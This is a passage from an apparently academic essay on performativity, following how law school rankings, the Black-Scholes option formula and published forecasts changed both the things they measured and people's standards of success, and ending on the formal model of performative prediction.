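5. *The measure is the whole standard.* Like the teacher who answered the visitor, people think that a good school is simply one with high scores.

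Mäki's line between causing and constituting falls between steps 3 and 4. How someone judges a lucky result shows which side of the line she is on. If the test happens to cover exactly the chapters that the pupils revised the night before, they might average 80 instead of the usual 70, even though the test is honest and correctly marked. At steps 1 to 3 she will think the school is no better than it was last year. At step 4 she will think it has improved in one respect. At step 5 she will call the school lucky only in the sense that it was lucky to become so good.

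A toy formula makes the difference between the steps more exact. Let M be the measured result and V everything else that people value in the school, both on a scale from 0 to 100. If people give the result itself a weight w, the goal as they hold it is

G_M = wM + (1 − w)V.

At steps 1 to 3, w is zero, although the contents of V change at step 3. At step 4, w is between zero and one, and at step 5 it is one. A school with M = 80 and V = 60 is worth 60 to people who treat the score only as evidence, 65 to people who give it a quarter of the weight, and 80 to people who count nothing else. The formula lets strength in one respect make up for weakness in another, which may be wrong for some people, who might hold that no school with an average below 50 is good, however happy its pupils are.

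The town that came to equate good care with fast care may have gone no further than step 3. If its residents learned that a hospital had earned five stars by moving patients to a list that wasn't counted, they would probably call it slow and therefore poor, because they value speed and treat the stars only as evidence of it. The steps can combine, since a measure that has become part of the standard usually keeps changing the object. Two people may also place the same measure on different steps.

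### Where the looping effect belongs

In *Kinds of People* (2007), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a *looping effect* in which experts classify people, the people change in response, and the classification then has to change because it no longer fits them. His example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. The first patients had the expected symptoms, with two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was seventeen. Having many personalities became part of the standard set of symptoms, and therapists tried to bring out still more as part of the treatment. In 1983 Hacking said confidently that there would never be "split bars", where people with multiple personality would socialize as gay people did in gay bars, but he went to one in 1991.

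He thinks the label did this together with clinics, television talk shows, experts and popular beliefs about childhood abuse. He thinks it true that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985, but finds that wording too contentious because it leads to pointless debates about whether the condition is real. He prefers to say that in 1955 people did not experience themselves, or deal with their families and employers, as multiples, and that by 1985 this had become a way to be a person.

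Looping begins at step 2, because the people being classified are the object and they change. It reaches step 3 only if the classification that experts then revise is also a standard for judging success. If patients who know the stereotype of depression come to express it as guilt, psychiatrists may have to revise their description of depression (Tsou 2025), but few people regard meeting that description as an achievement. By contrast, if schools respond to published scores by drilling their pupils, and the district then raises the average it requires of a "good school" from 70 to 80, the loop has changed a standard for success.

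Hacking's critics reply that things other than people show the same instability. For example, doctors classify a bacterium as dangerous and attack it, the survivors mutate, and the doctors have to update their description. Laimann (*Capricious kinds*, 2017) thinks this debate misses the main problem, which is that many human kinds are hybrids of an underlying kind and a status that people attach to it. The bacteria do show that step 2 doesn't require the object to understand anything, though from step 3 upwards somebody has to judge.

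### Some hard cases

A thermometer belongs at step 1. A patient who has just drunk hot tea may have a high reading, but no doctor would conclude that the tea gave him a fever. If a nursery sends home every child whose thermometer shows 38 degrees or more, the reading determines who goes home, as an umpire's decision determines who leaves the field, but it does not determine who is ill.

To become a chess grandmaster in the usual way, a player must reach a rating of 2500 and achieve certain tournament results against strong opponents. Meeting these requirements makes her a grandmaster, but it is only evidence that she plays well. A brilliant player who has never entered a tournament is therefore not a grandmaster, however well she plays. As with Rawls's bets, the games must also have taken place properly. A player who bribed her opponents has not earned the title, even if her rating and results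 match an honest player's.

An election count is harder to place because "the result" can mean either the votes each candidate received or the totals officials announce. In a simple contest between two candidates, whoever receives more valid votes wins, and there is no further test of who really won (step 5). But officials can miscount those votes, which is why recounts make sense. Suppose they announce 10,012 votes to 10,009, and a recount finds five of the loser's ballots in the winner's pile. The true totals are 10,007 to 10,014, so the announcement was wrong from the start. Once the time for challenges has passed, however, the declared totals may decide who takes office even if they are mistaken.

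An official poverty line is often 60% of the median household income. If the median is £30,000, the line is £18,000, and a family on £17,500 is officially poor. If a recession lowers the median to £28,000, the line falls to £16,800, and the same family is no longer officially poor, though its income hasn't changed. Anyone who finds this absurd still has an idea of poverty separate from the line, so they are not at step 5. They may still be at step 3, if years of seeing such statistics have led them to think of poverty as having much less than other people rather than as going hungry. A minister with a legal duty to reduce the official rate could treat the line as the only standard for whether she has met that duty, while agreeing that it is only evidence of hardship.

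Rank alone determines whether a university is in the top ten of a particular list. That does not make rank any part of being a good university, but the two are easy to confuse because people use the phrase "a top university" for both. Suppose a university rises eight places because the publisher changed its formula. An applicant who thinks the university is no better than last year is treating rank as evidence. Another applicant thinks it has improved because employers prefer graduates of highly ranked universities, so a degree from there is now worth more. She may well be right, but she is still at step 2, because the rank has changed what the university can do for her only by changing how employers behave. She would be at step 4 only if she thought a higher rank made a university better even when no employer read the list.

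## How law school rankings changed law schools and the idea of a good one

Sociologists have studied the effects of rankings most closely in American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked every year since 1990. Espeland and Sauder's 2007 study rests on 136 interviews, mostly with deans, other administrators and professors, and their book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016) draws on more than 200. They argue that the rankings changed both law schools and what people in legal education thought a good law school was. Other researchers have tested parts of this argument statistically, and their results support the first claim much better than the second.

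At the time of the study, 40% of a school's score came from its reputation, which U.S. News measured by surveying law professors and, separately, lawyers and judges. Selectivity counted for 25%, based mainly on entering students' college grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores. Graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam counted for 20%, and faculty resources, such as spending per student and library size, for 15%. The magazine then rescaled the totals so that the top school scored 100. In an example from Sauder and Lancaster (2006), *Do Rankings Matter?*, if Yale's total is 22 and the University of Alabama's is 10.4, Alabama's published score is 47.3. Until 2003, the magazine ranked the top 50 schools individually and grouped the other 130 or so into three lower tiers.

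Commensuration is sociologists' term for turning different qualities into quantities on a common scale. Espeland and Sauder treat it as one of the two main ways in which rankings change schools, along with self-fulfilling prophecy. One law school may train advocates for poor tenants in its own city, and another may train future professors. Before the ranking, a person could reasonably have declined to say which was better. Now the two schools are ranked a definite number of places apart, by a formula that takes no account of the tenants. The formula's weights are also chosen, and Sauder and Lancaster see no inherent reason why the number of volumes in the library should make up 0.75% of a school's quality.

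Converting the scores into ranks distorts them further. Stake (2006), in *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation*, found that in the 2005 edition any two schools between 39th and 102nd place were closer in score than the schools in 1st and 6th. He reasons that if a student could sensibly prefer sixth-placed Chicago to first-placed Yale, she could just as sensibly prefer Kansas, at 100th, to Ohio State, at 39th. Sauder and Lancaster report that about 68% of the top 50 changed rank in a typical year, and they attribute most of this movement to differences too small to mean anything.

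### Four ways for a ranking to come true

Espeland and Sauder describe four ways a ranking can create the differences it reports. Applicants react to small changes in rank. Earlier rankings influence the people who fill in the reputation surveys. Universities consider rank when deciding how much money a law school gets. Schools also reshape themselves to fit the ranking formula.

Their interviews include a case of the first route, involving two schools that admitted many of the same applicants. Most of these applicants chose one school until the other overtook it in the ranking, and then most chose the other. The teaching at either school is unlikely to have changed enough in a year to explain this.

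Sauder and Lancaster looked for the same effect in admissions figures from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself across years to rule out the effect of lasting advantages such as an attractive city. Within the top 50, a school that rose one place received about 19 more applications, and the share of admitted students who enrolled rose by 0.18 percentage points. The share of its applicants with an LSAT score of at least 160, on a scale from 120 to 180, rose by 0.13 percentage points.

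They also found that one extra percentage point of these strong applicants was associated with a later rank about half a place higher. Multiplying the two estimates gives a rough measure of this loop's strength. A rise of ten places would bring 1.3 points more strong applicants, and that increase would raise a later ranking by about two-thirds of a place. On these figures, the response of applicants alone is much too weak to produce the "vicious cycle" described by one administrator whose school had fallen from the second tier to the third, although the calculation leaves out donors, employers and new professors.

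Individual schools sometimes lost far more applicants than average. After the University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, its applications dropped by nearly 20%, from 1,915 to 1,536, while applications to top-tier schools dropped by 9% on average. It lost 170 of its 614 applicants with high LSAT scores. Sauder and Lancaster also describe the University of Akron, where applications rose by 8% after it moved up from the bottom tier, compared with 5% at schools that stayed there. But they found no statistically significant difference in applications between the lower three tiers, so Akron is a weak example.

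Evidence that a fall in the rankings can affect a law school's budget comes mainly from interviews. One dean described trustees who respond to a fall by asking "why should we give you more money?" Less money could well lead to a further fall, since spending is part of the ranking formula, but such accounts don't show how often this happened or how much money was involved.

LSAT scores provide some evidence that law schools conformed to the rankings formula. Stake examined the scores of entering classes over seven years. The 75th percentile score, which a quarter of the class exceeds, rose by 0.22 points a year, while the 25th percentile score rose by 0.47. He argues that schools can do little to raise the first number through admissions decisions, because most would have accepted nearly all applicants above it anyway, but that they can raise the second by rejecting people with lower scores.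 He concedes that a growing applicant pool may explain part of the increase. That would not obviously explain why the lower figure rose about twice as fast, so it seems likely that many schools were choosing students with the formula in mind.

### The reputation loop

The survey route has attracted the most attention because reputation made up the largest part of the score. A surveyed law professor has to rate every law school in the country, including many she knows almost nothing about. If she relies on last year's ranking, that ranking influences the survey of academics, which determines 25% of this year's score. Lawyers and judges, whose survey determines the other 15% for reputation, can do the same. Stake calls this an echo effect because the opinion U.S. News publishes in the spring comes back to it in the autumn survey responses.

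A simple calculation shows what such a loop would do. Let R be a school's reputation score and F the average of everything else in the formula, so that its overall score is

K = 0.4R + 0.6F.

Suppose a school's reputation score R is 80 and its score on the other factors F is 60, which makes its overall score K 68. If the people in both surveys move their opinions a tenth of the way from R towards K each year, the next surveys give the school 78.8. As long as F stays the same, the gap between R and F shrinks by 6% a year and halves in about eleven years. R eventually converges on 60. Reputation still has a nominal weight of 40%, but it no longer contains any information that isn't already in F. The agreement of professors and lawyers with the ranking is then not independent confirmation of it, though a reader would take it that way.

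*Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* (Stake and Alexeev, 2015) shows that a score combining a factor that echoes past rankings with an independent factor converges on the independent one. The loop therefore slows a school's rise or fall, but it would preserve the magazine's first ranking indefinitely only if the other factors echoed too, and some of them do. The paper estimates that a 17-point rise in a school's overall score lifts its students' median LSAT score by about one point the following year and about 2.5 points over five years. Graduates' bar passage rate showed no such direct response.

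Schools also gain more from manipulating their rank when a higher rank attracts better applicants. In one example, a school admits a smaller class for one year, which raises its median LSAT score from 160 to 164 and improves its rank. Better applicants then apply, so the school can return to its old size the next year and still keep part of the gain.

In 1998 the legal scholar Richard Schmalbeck found that law schools' reputations among academics were stable, and that a fall in rank one year did not lower a school's reputation score in the next survey. Stake and Alexeev point out that he had little data. In 2006 Stake used surveys from 1990 to 2004 to test whether a gap between a school's reputation rank and its overall rank predicted a change in its reputation rank a year later. Before 1997 it did, and the reputation rank closed about 10% of the gap each year. A school with the 10th best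 reputation but an overall rank of 20th would therefore have slipped to about 11th in reputation after a year. In later years the estimate fell to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. Stake had predicted such a decline, because rankings have less room to change reputations once the two agree.

Among lawyers and judges, he found the opposite pattern, with a weaker effect in the early years and a stronger one later. He suggests this may be because students who had chosen their schools partly by rank were by then practising law and answering the survey. If so, the ranking gained influence as new people replaced old ones. He adds that lawyers may also have taken longer to notice the rankings.

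Stake and Alexeev repeated the test with reputation scores from 1998 to 2013, using a method designed for figures that change slowly from year to year, which can appear to influence each other merely because they are persistent. They found that the overall score did affect later reputation among academics, but the evidence came mostly from the 96 schools that had never been in the top 40. The effect was not significant for the 52 schools that had, though they warn that the method is unreliable with so few schools. It makes sense that professors would defer to the magazine more about schools they know less well. A change of one standard deviation in the overall score shifted academic reputation by about a third of a standard deviation over five years.

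Studies of other rankings are consistent with this. Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman, who study higher education, found in 2010 that the published U.S. News ranks of American colleges affected later reputation scores, even after accounting for earlier reputation and changes in the colleges' performance. A year later they examined the first three years of the world university rankings that began in 2004 in the Times Higher Education Supplement. The first ranking influenced later reputation scores, but the second had no detectable influence on changes in the third year. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Like Stake's results for academics, these findings suggest that a ranking influences expert opinion most when it is new.

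Arewa, Morriss and Henderson (2014) argue in *Enduring Hierarchies in American Legal Education* that the hierarchy of law schools existed before the U.S. News rankings. According to the ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings*, they found little movement between segments of the hierarchy since the 1920s. They also found that, long before the magazine published a ranking, there were signs of the competition that critics now blame on it. Yale would probably be a leading law school today even if U.S. News had never ranked law schools. The rankings seem instead to have affected the order of schools that were nearly equal, and what those schools did to stay ahead of each other.

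### Gaming, changed schools and a changed standard

For years, U.S. News counted only full-time students in a school's LSAT and grade figures. A school could therefore raise its published median without changing whom it admitted, by offering its weakest applicants places on a part-time programme. In 2009 U.S. News began to count part-time students as well. Schools also gamed the rankings by encouraging applications from people with no chance of a place, which made the schools look more selective, and by giving temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates so that they would count as employed.

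Other responses changed the schools themselves. Deans told Espeland and Sauder that they spent far more on marketing, including expensive brochures for the people who fill in the survey. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores. Careers offices that used to give advice now concentrated on maximizing employment figures. These changes affected students, including any who lost scholarships because of their LSAT scores, whether or not anyone's idea of a good law school had also changed.

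The third effect is on the idea of a good law school. Espeland and Sauder argue that LSAT scores, once one sign of merit among several, increasingly came to define it in admissions. Some schools had a mission to open the profession to people with weaker scores, such as working adults or members of poor communities. The ranking formula penalised them for this, and administrators described pressure to give the mission up. If people at such a school came to think that a higher median score had made it better, and stopped seeing access as part of its quality, their idea of a good law school would have changed.

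Stake thinks that criteria missing from a ranking begin to seem less important to readers. Because the table looks so objective, an applicant may stop caring about good teaching or about living near her family. In his admissions example, a school chooses between a candidate who scored 163 on the LSAT and spent college at parties, and one who scored 161 after serving as a soldier and starting a successful business. A school that follows the ranking formula will prefer the first. But a dean could make that choice while still believing that the second would be the better lawyer, in which case the ranking has changed her decision without changing her idea of a good candidate.

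Many deans seem to have been in this position. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited law schools signed a letter to applicants that criticised the U.S. News rankings for not measuring much of what students cared about, including teaching quality and faculty diversity. Deans who had adopted the magazine's criteria as their own would probably not have signed. Even one of the few deans who liked the rankings told the interviewers that "our career goals haven't changed, but now we have metrics". Another described the rankings as an outside pressure that nobody could ignore, valid or not, because prospective students, employers and university administrators all used them.

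Applicants' behaviour is just as ambiguous. The students who switched between the two schools may have valued rank for itself, or only because they thought it indicated better teaching or would help them find a job. Stake and Alexeev found no sign that employers responded to changes in rank, in either starting salaries or the share of graduates with jobs, so anyone who switched to improve their job prospects may have been mistaken.

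The statistical studies cannot settle the matter, because they track applications, scores and survey answers, not the criteria behind a judgement. Stake and Alexeev checked whether professors were following the LSAT figures printed next to the overall scores. When they put both into one calculation, only the overall score predicted reputation. This is slight evidence against the idea that test scores alone had become the standard, but it does not show what the professors thought the overall score meant.

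The interviews are good evidence that admissions staff talked and acted as if scores were what mattered, and that people with other priorities felt they were losing. They are weaker evidence of a change over time, since nobody had asked similar people the same questions before 1990, and interviewees who resented the rankings had a reason to blame them. The change is also likely to be hardest to find where it is most complete, because people who have always thought of merit as a high score don't remember an older standard whose loss they could report. On this evidence, it is well established that rankings changed what law schools did, and plausible but unproven that they changed what many people there thought a good law school was.

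### The boycott

In November 2022, Yale Law School, which had come first in every edition, announced it would no longer take part. Harvard followed the same day, and dozens of other schools joined over the next few months, including most of the leading ones. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting careers in public service, because it gave little credit for graduates on fellowships their school paid for. She also thought it put too much weight on test scores and grades, and rewarded schools for giving scholarships to high scorers rather than to students who needed the money more.

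U.S. News continued to rank them all. It announced in January 2023 that it would rely on surveys and on data that schools already had to publish for the American Bar Association, the body that accredits them. The law school of the University of Chicago had kept cooperating, and its dean had remarked that most of the information was public anyway. The magazine also changed the formula:

| Component | Approximate weight before the boycott | Weight in the 2023 edition |
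|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Test scores, grades and acceptance rate | 21% | 10% |
| Employment after graduation | 18% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam | 3% | 25% |
| Faculty, library and other resources | 18% | 7% |

The new formula now gave full credit for the fellowships. Yale shared first place with Stanford that year. Further down the list, the formula made ranks more volatile, and schools rose or fell many places without having changed much. In 2025, U.S. News was still publishing the ranking and including schools that had withdrawn.

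A law school can refuse to supply data, but a publisher can still rank it using public data. A chess player, by contrast, who never enters a tournament has no rating. The effects of a school's rank come from applicants, trustees and survey respondents, who never joined the boycott. The schools that led the boycott also had the least to fear from it. Most of the evidence that rank affects academic reputation comes from schools outside the top 40, where a dean who ignored the ranking would be taking a real risk.

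The boycott counts against the most extreme version of Espeland and Sauder's claim. Yale criticised the formula by appealing to public service and access to the profession. It could not have done so if being a good law school had come to mean only being high on the list. Schools could evidently still appeal to those older purposes after more than thirty years of rankings, and doing so helped to change the weights.

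The new formula also makes it possible to test the more moderate version. If schools had favoured high LSAT scores only for their rank, they should have cared less about them once U.S. News cut the test's weight to about 5%. If schools still turned away the soldier with 161 for the party-goer with 163, despite gaining much less from it, that would show that the scores had become part of what they meant by a good student. Researchers would have to allow for other reasons to want high scores, in particular that the LSAT helps to predict who will pass the bar exam, and bar passage now counts for far more in the rankings.

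## How an option-pricing formula changed the market it described

Options became a favourite test case for performativity largely because economists can measure how closely the market fits the model. An options exchange produces prices all day, and a formula from 1973 makes an exact prediction about them. Researchers who study law schools, by contrast, get one ranking a year and have no independent measure of how good a school is.

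A call is an option to buy, and a put is an option to sell. Each has a strike price, which is fixed in advance, and an expiry date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and a call lets its owner buy it for $100 in a year. If the share then costs $130, the call is worth $30. If the share costs $85, nobody would use the call, so it is worth nothing. What should someone pay for the call today?

### The formula and its prediction

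Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published an answer in 1973. Robert C. Merton, whose father had coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", reached the same equation by a different route. For a share that pays no dividends, and a call that its owner can use only on the final date, the price is

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂),

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

The formula has five inputs. S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years, r the interest rate on a riskless loan, and σ the share's volatility, a measure of how widely its price swings over a year. N(d) is the probability that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below d.

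If the $100 share has a volatility of 20%, the call with the $100 strike has a year to run, and the interest rate is 5%, then d₁ is 0.35 and d₂ is 0.15. N(d₁) is about 0.637 and N(d₂) about 0.560, so the call is worth $63.68 − $53.23 = $10.45.

The two terms also give the seller of the call a recipe to follow. She takes the buyer's $10.45, borrows $53.23, and buys 0.637 of a share for $63.68. If she keeps adjusting this holding, buying as the share price rises and selling as it falls, she ends the year with exactly what she owes the call's owner. If the call sold at any other price, somebody could use the recipe to make a riskless profit. The formula therefore contains no forecast of whether the share will go up.

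The recipe works only under strong assumptions. The share price must follow a log-normal random walk, moving in small random steps with no sudden jumps. Trading must cost nothing. Anyone must be able to borrow the full price of a share at the riskless rate and sell borrowed shares without penalty.

Volatility is the only input that nobody can look up. Traders therefore often start with an option's market price and solve the formula for σ, which is called the option's implied volatility. If the call above sold for $12.34, its implied volatility would be 25%.

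Economists can use this to test the formula. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on one share with the same final date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. At a volatility of 20%, a call with a strike of $110 should cost $6.04. If it sells for $4.86 while the call with a strike of $100 sells for $10.45, their implied volatilities are 17% and 20%, and the formula does not fit the prices.

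### Poor fit, close fit and the skew

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options market, opened the same year the formula appeared. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo tell its history in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003). They argue that the formula succeeded because the market changed to fit it, not because it described price patterns that already existed.

MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, describes the formula as only a rough approximation of option prices at first. The mathematician Edward Thorp and his partner Kassouf regularly earned far more than the riskless rate by combining shares with warrants, a type of call option, and hedging the risk. They could not have done this if prices had followed the formula. Option prices in earlier booms had also usually been too high, so buyers could seldom exercise their options at a profit.

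By the late 1970s the formula fit market prices much more closely, according to tests by the economist Mark Rubinstein. For two options that differed only in strike price, he found the single volatility that made the larger of the two pricing errors as small as possible. Whatever the true volatility was, the formula had to be wrong by at least that much on one of the two. For the calls at $10.45 and $4.86, this minimum error is about 7.4%. *Implied Binomial Trees* (Rubinstein, 1994) reports errors of around 2% for options on 30 large companies' shares between 1976 and 1978. Rubinstein considered that good enough for a working guide, though not for professional dealers.

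In the third phase, the fit broke down. Rubinstein's figures for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compare calls with strikes about 9% below the index and about 9% above it:

| Year | Minimum error, as a share of the option's price | Minimum error per $100 of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% | 4 cents |
| 1987 | 1.6% | 12 cents |
| 1988 | 7.0% | 55 cents |
| 1989 | 7.7% | 60 cents |
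| 1990 | 11.2% | 91 cents |
| 1991 | 13.1% | 89 cents |
| 1992 (to August) | 15.3% | 86 cents |

The errors had a consistent direction. In 1986, implied volatility was about 18.5% at the low strikes and 17% at the high ones. By 1992, it was 19% at the low strikes and 12.5% at the high ones. Traders call this slope the skew, or more loosely the smile. A put with a low strike pays out only after a large fall in the index, so the skew means people were paying extra for protection against a crash. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* shows the same slope in prices from January 1994.

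These figures are much better evidence of the decline than of the improvement. From 1986, Rubinstein tested the same kind of option every year. His earlier figure comes from options on individual shares, and his series has no data for the exchange's first three years. The claim that the fit was poor in 1973 depends on Thorp's profits and similar evidence, which comes from other markets and doesn't use the same test.

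### How traders and regulators may have improved the fit

Black sold traders sheets of theoretical option prices, which they used on the exchange floor. A trader might have a sheet that lists the $100 call at $10.45 and the $110 call at $6.04, while the $110 call is selling for $4.86. She sells 100 of the $100 calls and buys 142 of the $110 calls. When the share price rises by a dollar, the $100 call gains about 64 cents and the $110 call about 45 cents, so her gains and losses from small movements in the share price nearly cancel out. If the $110 calls rise to $6.04, she makes about $168.

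When a trader buys the cheap option and sells the expensive one, she pushes their prices closer together. If enough traders do the same, the two implied volatilities converge, as Rubinstein's test requires. But their trades need not bring that shared volatility to the correct level, so all the options on a share could satisfy the test and still be too expensive.

The formula's assumptions also became more realistic. MacKenzie calls them "wildly unrealistic" as a description of the market in 1973. Commissions were high, people who lent out shares for others to sell kept the proceeds as security, and the Federal Reserve's Regulation T prohibited investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later relaxed that rule for dealers who made markets in options. These dealers could borrow the full cost of the shares they held as a hedge if they held close to the number the formula prescribed.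 Use of the formula thus helped make true its assumption that shares could be bought entirely on credit.

The formula's influence on the other assumptions is harder to isolate. The exchange's lawyer recalled that, once the formula was available, he "never heard the word 'gambling' again in relation to options". A more respectable market could attract more trade and lower its costs. Dealers with a way to hedge were also willing to sell options more cheaply. But computers and a political movement in favour of free markets also moved the market closer to those assumptions, and would have done so without Black and Scholes.

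### Portfolio insurance and the 1987 crash

Using a model can also make a market less like the model, which MacKenzie calls counterperformativity. His main candidate is portfolio insurance, a technique for protecting funds that owned shares against a fall in prices. A fund could buy puts, or it could imitate them by following the recipe and holding fewer shares as prices fell. With the inputs from the worked example, a fund that started with the equivalent of 100 shares would keep 64 of them at a price of $100, 43 at $90 and 22 at $80. If the price suddenly fell from $100 to $80, the fund would have to sell 42 of its 64 shares.

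That is harmless if the fund is small. The formula assumes that anyone can trade at the current price without moving it. If many large funds follow the recipe at once, their sales push the price down further, so the recipe requires them to sell more. The share price may start to jump, and the recipe fails when it does.

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, and futures contracts on it, which should track the index, fell by 29%. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) describes the night that followed at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded. Traders who had lost money had to pay those who had gained, and that night they owed twenty times the usual amount of about $120 million. Early the next morning $400 million was still missing. A bank agreed to cover it three minutes before trading was due to start.

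Funds with portfolio insurance often sold futures instead of shares, so if their selling mattered, futures would be expected to fall further than shares, as they did. But the larger fall doesn't show who was selling, and share prices also fell in many other countries that month. In *Is Economics Performative?*, MacKenzie (2006) says only that portfolio insurance may have made the crash worse.

In New Left Review, MacKenzie and the literary theorist Alice Bamford distinguish counterperformativity from an ordinary misfire. Models misfire constantly, because no market behaves exactly as a model assumes. If news of a war had caused the crash, the formula would have misfired, but not because anyone had used it. Counterperformativity occurs only when using the model "actively undermines the postulates of the model", as the funds' selling would have done.

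Using a model could also make it less accurate if a regulator wrote it into a rule. If banks could hold smaller reserves against positions that a formula rates as safe, they would have a reason to look for positions whose risk the formula understates. The more of these they held, the worse the formula would describe their risks. This would be gaming as well as counterperformativity, whereas the funds that sold in 1987 were using their model as its designers intended.

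### Did the formula make itself true?

Nicolas Brisset, a historian of economic thought, argues in *On Performativity* (2017) that the formula never became self-fulfilling. He takes the crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the formula. The theory's obvious weak point is its assumption that prices move in small random steps. MacKenzie himself cites a calculation that, if prices had been log-normal, the fall in index futures on 19 October would have had a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Traders could not make large falls that rare, even by following their price sheets faithfully.

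Brisset is right about share prices, but the formula also predicts option prices, and traders can make that prediction come true even while the assumption about shares remains false. Rubinstein's figures show that option prices were very close to the formula's in 1986, a year before the crash. If a crash was possible all along, protection against it was probably too cheap in 1986, and traders who charged for the same volatility at every strike were following the formula more closely than the risks. So the false assumption may even support MacKenzie's claim about option prices.

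The formula may instead have fitted because it was roughly right. MacKenzie anticipates this objection, which holds that traders only gradually learned the correct way to price options. Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, gives the model a smaller role. Trading volume surged after 1973, but he finds that not every aspect of pricing changed as abruptly. He concludes that the model formalized and refined what option traders were already doing, and that the new exchange directly caused the growth in trading.

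MacKenzie replies that prices moved away from the formula again after 1987, which they should not have done if it were simply correct. He cites research showing that the skew is too large to be just a correction for the true frequency of large falls. This counts against the argument that the formula was a good approximation while nobody expected a crash, and that traders sensibly changed their prices once they had seen one. He suggests, tentatively, that the skew is a collective defence by traders in a market that had nearly collapsed. Rubinstein called the change in pricing "crash-o-phobia", and it seems simpler to suppose that each trader was frightened, which requires no cooperation.

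Better evidence from the early years would help most to settle the dispute. The market before 1973 is hard to test because researchers could generally get only brokers' quotations for options, not the prices people paid. But a record of trades on the Chicago exchange between 1973 and 1976 could show whether implied volatilities converged as traders began using Black's sheets. Any options Black left off his sheets would be a useful comparison, because cheaper trading should have improved their prices too.

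Mistakes in the sheets would be even more informative. Black had to estimate each share's volatility, and some of his estimates must have been wrong. Suppose a share's volatility was 20% both before and after a sheet came out, but Black used 25% and so printed $12.34 for a call that should have cost $10.45. If the market price then rose towards $12.34, traders were following the sheet. If it stayed near $10.45, they had another way of judging the call's value, as one would expect from Mixon's account.

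A third possibility is that the formula was still right after 1987 and market prices were wrong. If so, anyone who sold low-strike options and bought high-strike ones between 1988 and 1992 should have made considerable profits. Rubinstein did not test this, but he doubted that such large profits would have gone untaken. Even if someone did make them, four or five years without another crash is too short to show that insurance against crashes was overpriced.

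The breakdown after 1987 is good evidence that traders did not have to price options by the formula, but much weaker evidence that their use of it produced the earlier close fit, which could have had other causes. In a newspaper article reposted by Today in the Markets, MacKenzie says it is plausible that Black's sheets moved prices towards the model's prediction, but that "one cannot be certain".

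### Why the traders' goal did not change

Even if MacKenzie is right about everything, the formula changed only the market it described. Option prices changed, as did the rules and costs of trading. Traders wanted to make money both before and after 1973, and they could check whether they were succeeding by counting their cash, without the formula. They stopped charging for the same volatility at every strike when doing so came to look dangerous. They kept quoting implied volatilities, but as a convenient unit for comparing prices that no longer fit the model.

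This makes options a poor guide to what may have happened in law schools. A dean who comes to think that a higher median test score makes her school better has changed her idea of success, whereas the trader with the price sheet has found a new way to pursue a goal he already had. In Mäki's terms, the links between the formula and the market are causal, and the case can be explained without a constitutive measure.

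Contracts that banks negotiate privately with their clients come closest to being an exception. Some are so specialized that they have no market price, and both sides may then use a theoretical price, from the formula or one of its descendants, to judge whether a deal is fair. The bank may also have to use that price to work out whether it is making a profit while the contract runs, so the model helps determine what counts as a profit in the bank's accounts during that time. But the final payment depends on the price of the underlying asset, and a bank that sold the contract too cheaply will lose money even if the price looked fair.

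## Mathematical models of predictions and standards that move

Traders who followed Black's price sheets may have moved option prices towards the numbers on the sheets. Economists had already asked the more general question of whether a forecast can still be right if people react to it. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that it could not, because a forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that made it wrong. There are now precise models of forecasts that change what they predict, but models of standards that change are newer and less settled.

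### Forecasts that come true after publication

Two papers answered Morgenstern's worry in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, where voters may rally to the favourite or the underdog.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some of her supporters stay at home when she looks safe. Each percentage point the forecast is above 50% lowers her share by a quarter of a point. If a newspaper publishes 60%, she gets 57.5%, so the forecast is wrong even though the newspaper knew exactly how people meant to vote. A forecast of 58% would be correct, because she would then get 58%.

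A number like 58 exists whenever the result responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain why in *Performative Prediction* with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs along the bottom, the result runs up the side, and a curve shows the result of each forecast. A forecast comes true wherever the curve meets the diagonal, because the forecast and the result are equal there. The curve cannot be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0% or above it at 100%, so an unbroken curve must meet it somewhere.

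*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that the 1954 papers showed that such a forecast exists but not how to find it efficiently. The newspaper can choose 58 only if it knows how many supporters will stay at home. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) used a more complicated model, of a whole economy under uncertainty, and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

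### Models that change their own data

Developers of predictive models usually fit a model to data, put it to use, and fit it again when newer data arrive. The standard theory assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaces this with a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the model's adjustable numbers. Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, so the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. With a different θ, the bank would have seen different defaults.

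If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case Z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

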